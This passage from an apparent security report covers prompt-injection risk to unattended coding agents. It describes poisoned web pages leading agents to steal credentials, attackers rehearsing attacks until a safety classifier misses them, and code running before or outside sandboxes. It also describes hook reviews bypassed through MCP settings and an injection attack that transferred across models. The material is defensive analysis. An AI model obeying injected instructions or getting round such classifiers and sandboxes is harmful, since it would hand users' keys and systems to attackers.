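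A classifier tends to make the same mistakes for all its users, unlike human reviewers. An attacker can install Claude Code himself, try different versions of an attack until one works, and then send that version to thousands of people. He can't rehearse on a particular developer this way. Khlaaf and Milanov similarly note that an attacker can use a model's answers to find and remove whatever looks suspicious. An average of 89% therefore probably overstates the protection against a patient attacker.

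### Leaving the agent to run

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under its previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, keeps three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. One of his agents ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for him to review. Anthropic selected the customers it featured, so their experience may not be typical, but the ninefold figure covers all use of Claude Code.

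A user who reviews an agent's overnight work in the morning can catch bad code before anyone uses it, but can't undo the theft of a key, which may take a few seconds at the start of the night.

Some users still supervise the agent when the stakes are high. Zhou returns to manual approval before Claude posts comments on a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. This is sensible, but an attack can also arrive during a routine task. If routine and sensitive tasks run under the same account, a poisoned web page in a routine session could lead to the theft of passwords for the live systems.

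### Sandboxes, hook reviews and narrower credentials

Limits on what the agent can reach matter more when no person is checking its actions. In OpenAI's illustration, about 93% of Codex's actions stayed inside its sandbox, which suggests that a sandbox can be practical. But Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and many tasks need network access.

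Sandboxes also have flaws. GitSpawn's program ran before the sandbox started, and the program in Manifold's Cursor case ran outside the sandbox even when the user had switched it on. Khlaaf and Milanov cite two recent flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox and argue that organisations running critical systems can't rely on such barriers. But an attacker who gets code running inside a working sandbox still needs another flaw to get out, and Friendly Fire didn't include an escape. It is unclear how many real attacks sandboxes have stopped, because a blocked attack may leave little for anyone to report.

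Requiring users to review project hooks brings back a human decision. According to Datadog Security Labs, OpenAI added a separate hook review to Codex in stages, ending with a full review screen at start-up in version 0.131.0. Datadog's researchers then looked for a way to run code without a hook, which suggests that the review works for what it covers, and found one in the project's MCP settings. The review also doesn't catch later changes to a script that an approved hook calls. Claude Code doesn't have the same hook review.

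Narrower credentials limit the damage if every other defence fails. At the Black Hat conference in August, Novee Security described flaws in the automated versions of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The vendors had fixed them before the talk. The Gemini CLI flaw was rated 10 for severity, the maximum. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026), an attacker could have stolen an access token, used it to tamper with Gemini CLI's source code, and so reached the organisations that use the tool. The same flaw would have been much less serious if the token could only read the code. Datadog's bug-report agent is the best real example of this protection, since it had no sensitive secrets for an attacker to steal.

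Researchers disagree about how tightly to restrict agents. Khlaaf and Milanov advise against giving untrusted material to any agent that can run arbitrary code. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, that the real problem is combining untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems in one process. Avoiding that combination seems more practical for most developers, because an agent can check a stranger's library for flaws without access to the developer's keys, but a coding agent that can't run code is much less useful.

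### Whether the protection is wearing away

None of the five steps has disappeared everywhere, but each has gone in at least some settings.

| Step | Where the user no longer takes it | Where the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Packages, web pages and log entries that the agent selects | Choosing a new project or plugin |
| Fetching | Background plugin updates | Installing a plugin for the first time |
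| Trusting | Non-interactive runs | Interactive sessions in a new folder |
| Approving | Auto mode, auto-review and broad rules | Manual mode, and after repeated blocks |
| Watching | Overnight sessions and unattended agents | Sensitive work, if the user chooses to |

Approving actions and watching the agent are the parts of the user's role that have changed fastest. Since August, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Approval by people was already a weak safeguard, so losing it matters less than it might seem. In the chat-group example, most people were protected because they didn't open the repository, and users still mostly make that choice themselves when the attack comes through a new project.

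The forecast is therefore most convincing for material that reaches an agent through its ordinary work, such as search results, error reports and updates to plugins the user already has. It is weaker for unfamiliar repositories and skills, because the user still chooses which of these to trust. That would change if agents began to search for and install new skills on their own.

More exposure doesn't have to mean more successful attacks. If agents read ten times as much material from strangers but followed malicious instructions one-twentieth as often, successful attacks would fall by half. Improvements of that size are possible, since in the Trajectory Labs test with permission checks off, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against the latest Claude models.

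The forecast would look wrong if attack success rates kept falling faster than exposure grew, in tests where independent researchers could adapt their attacks to each new release. A fall in confirmed compromises per unattended agent would be better evidence, but nobody publishes that figure. Friendly Fire is a reason for caution about the trend in models, because the attack Khlaaf and Milanov built for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked without changes on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.
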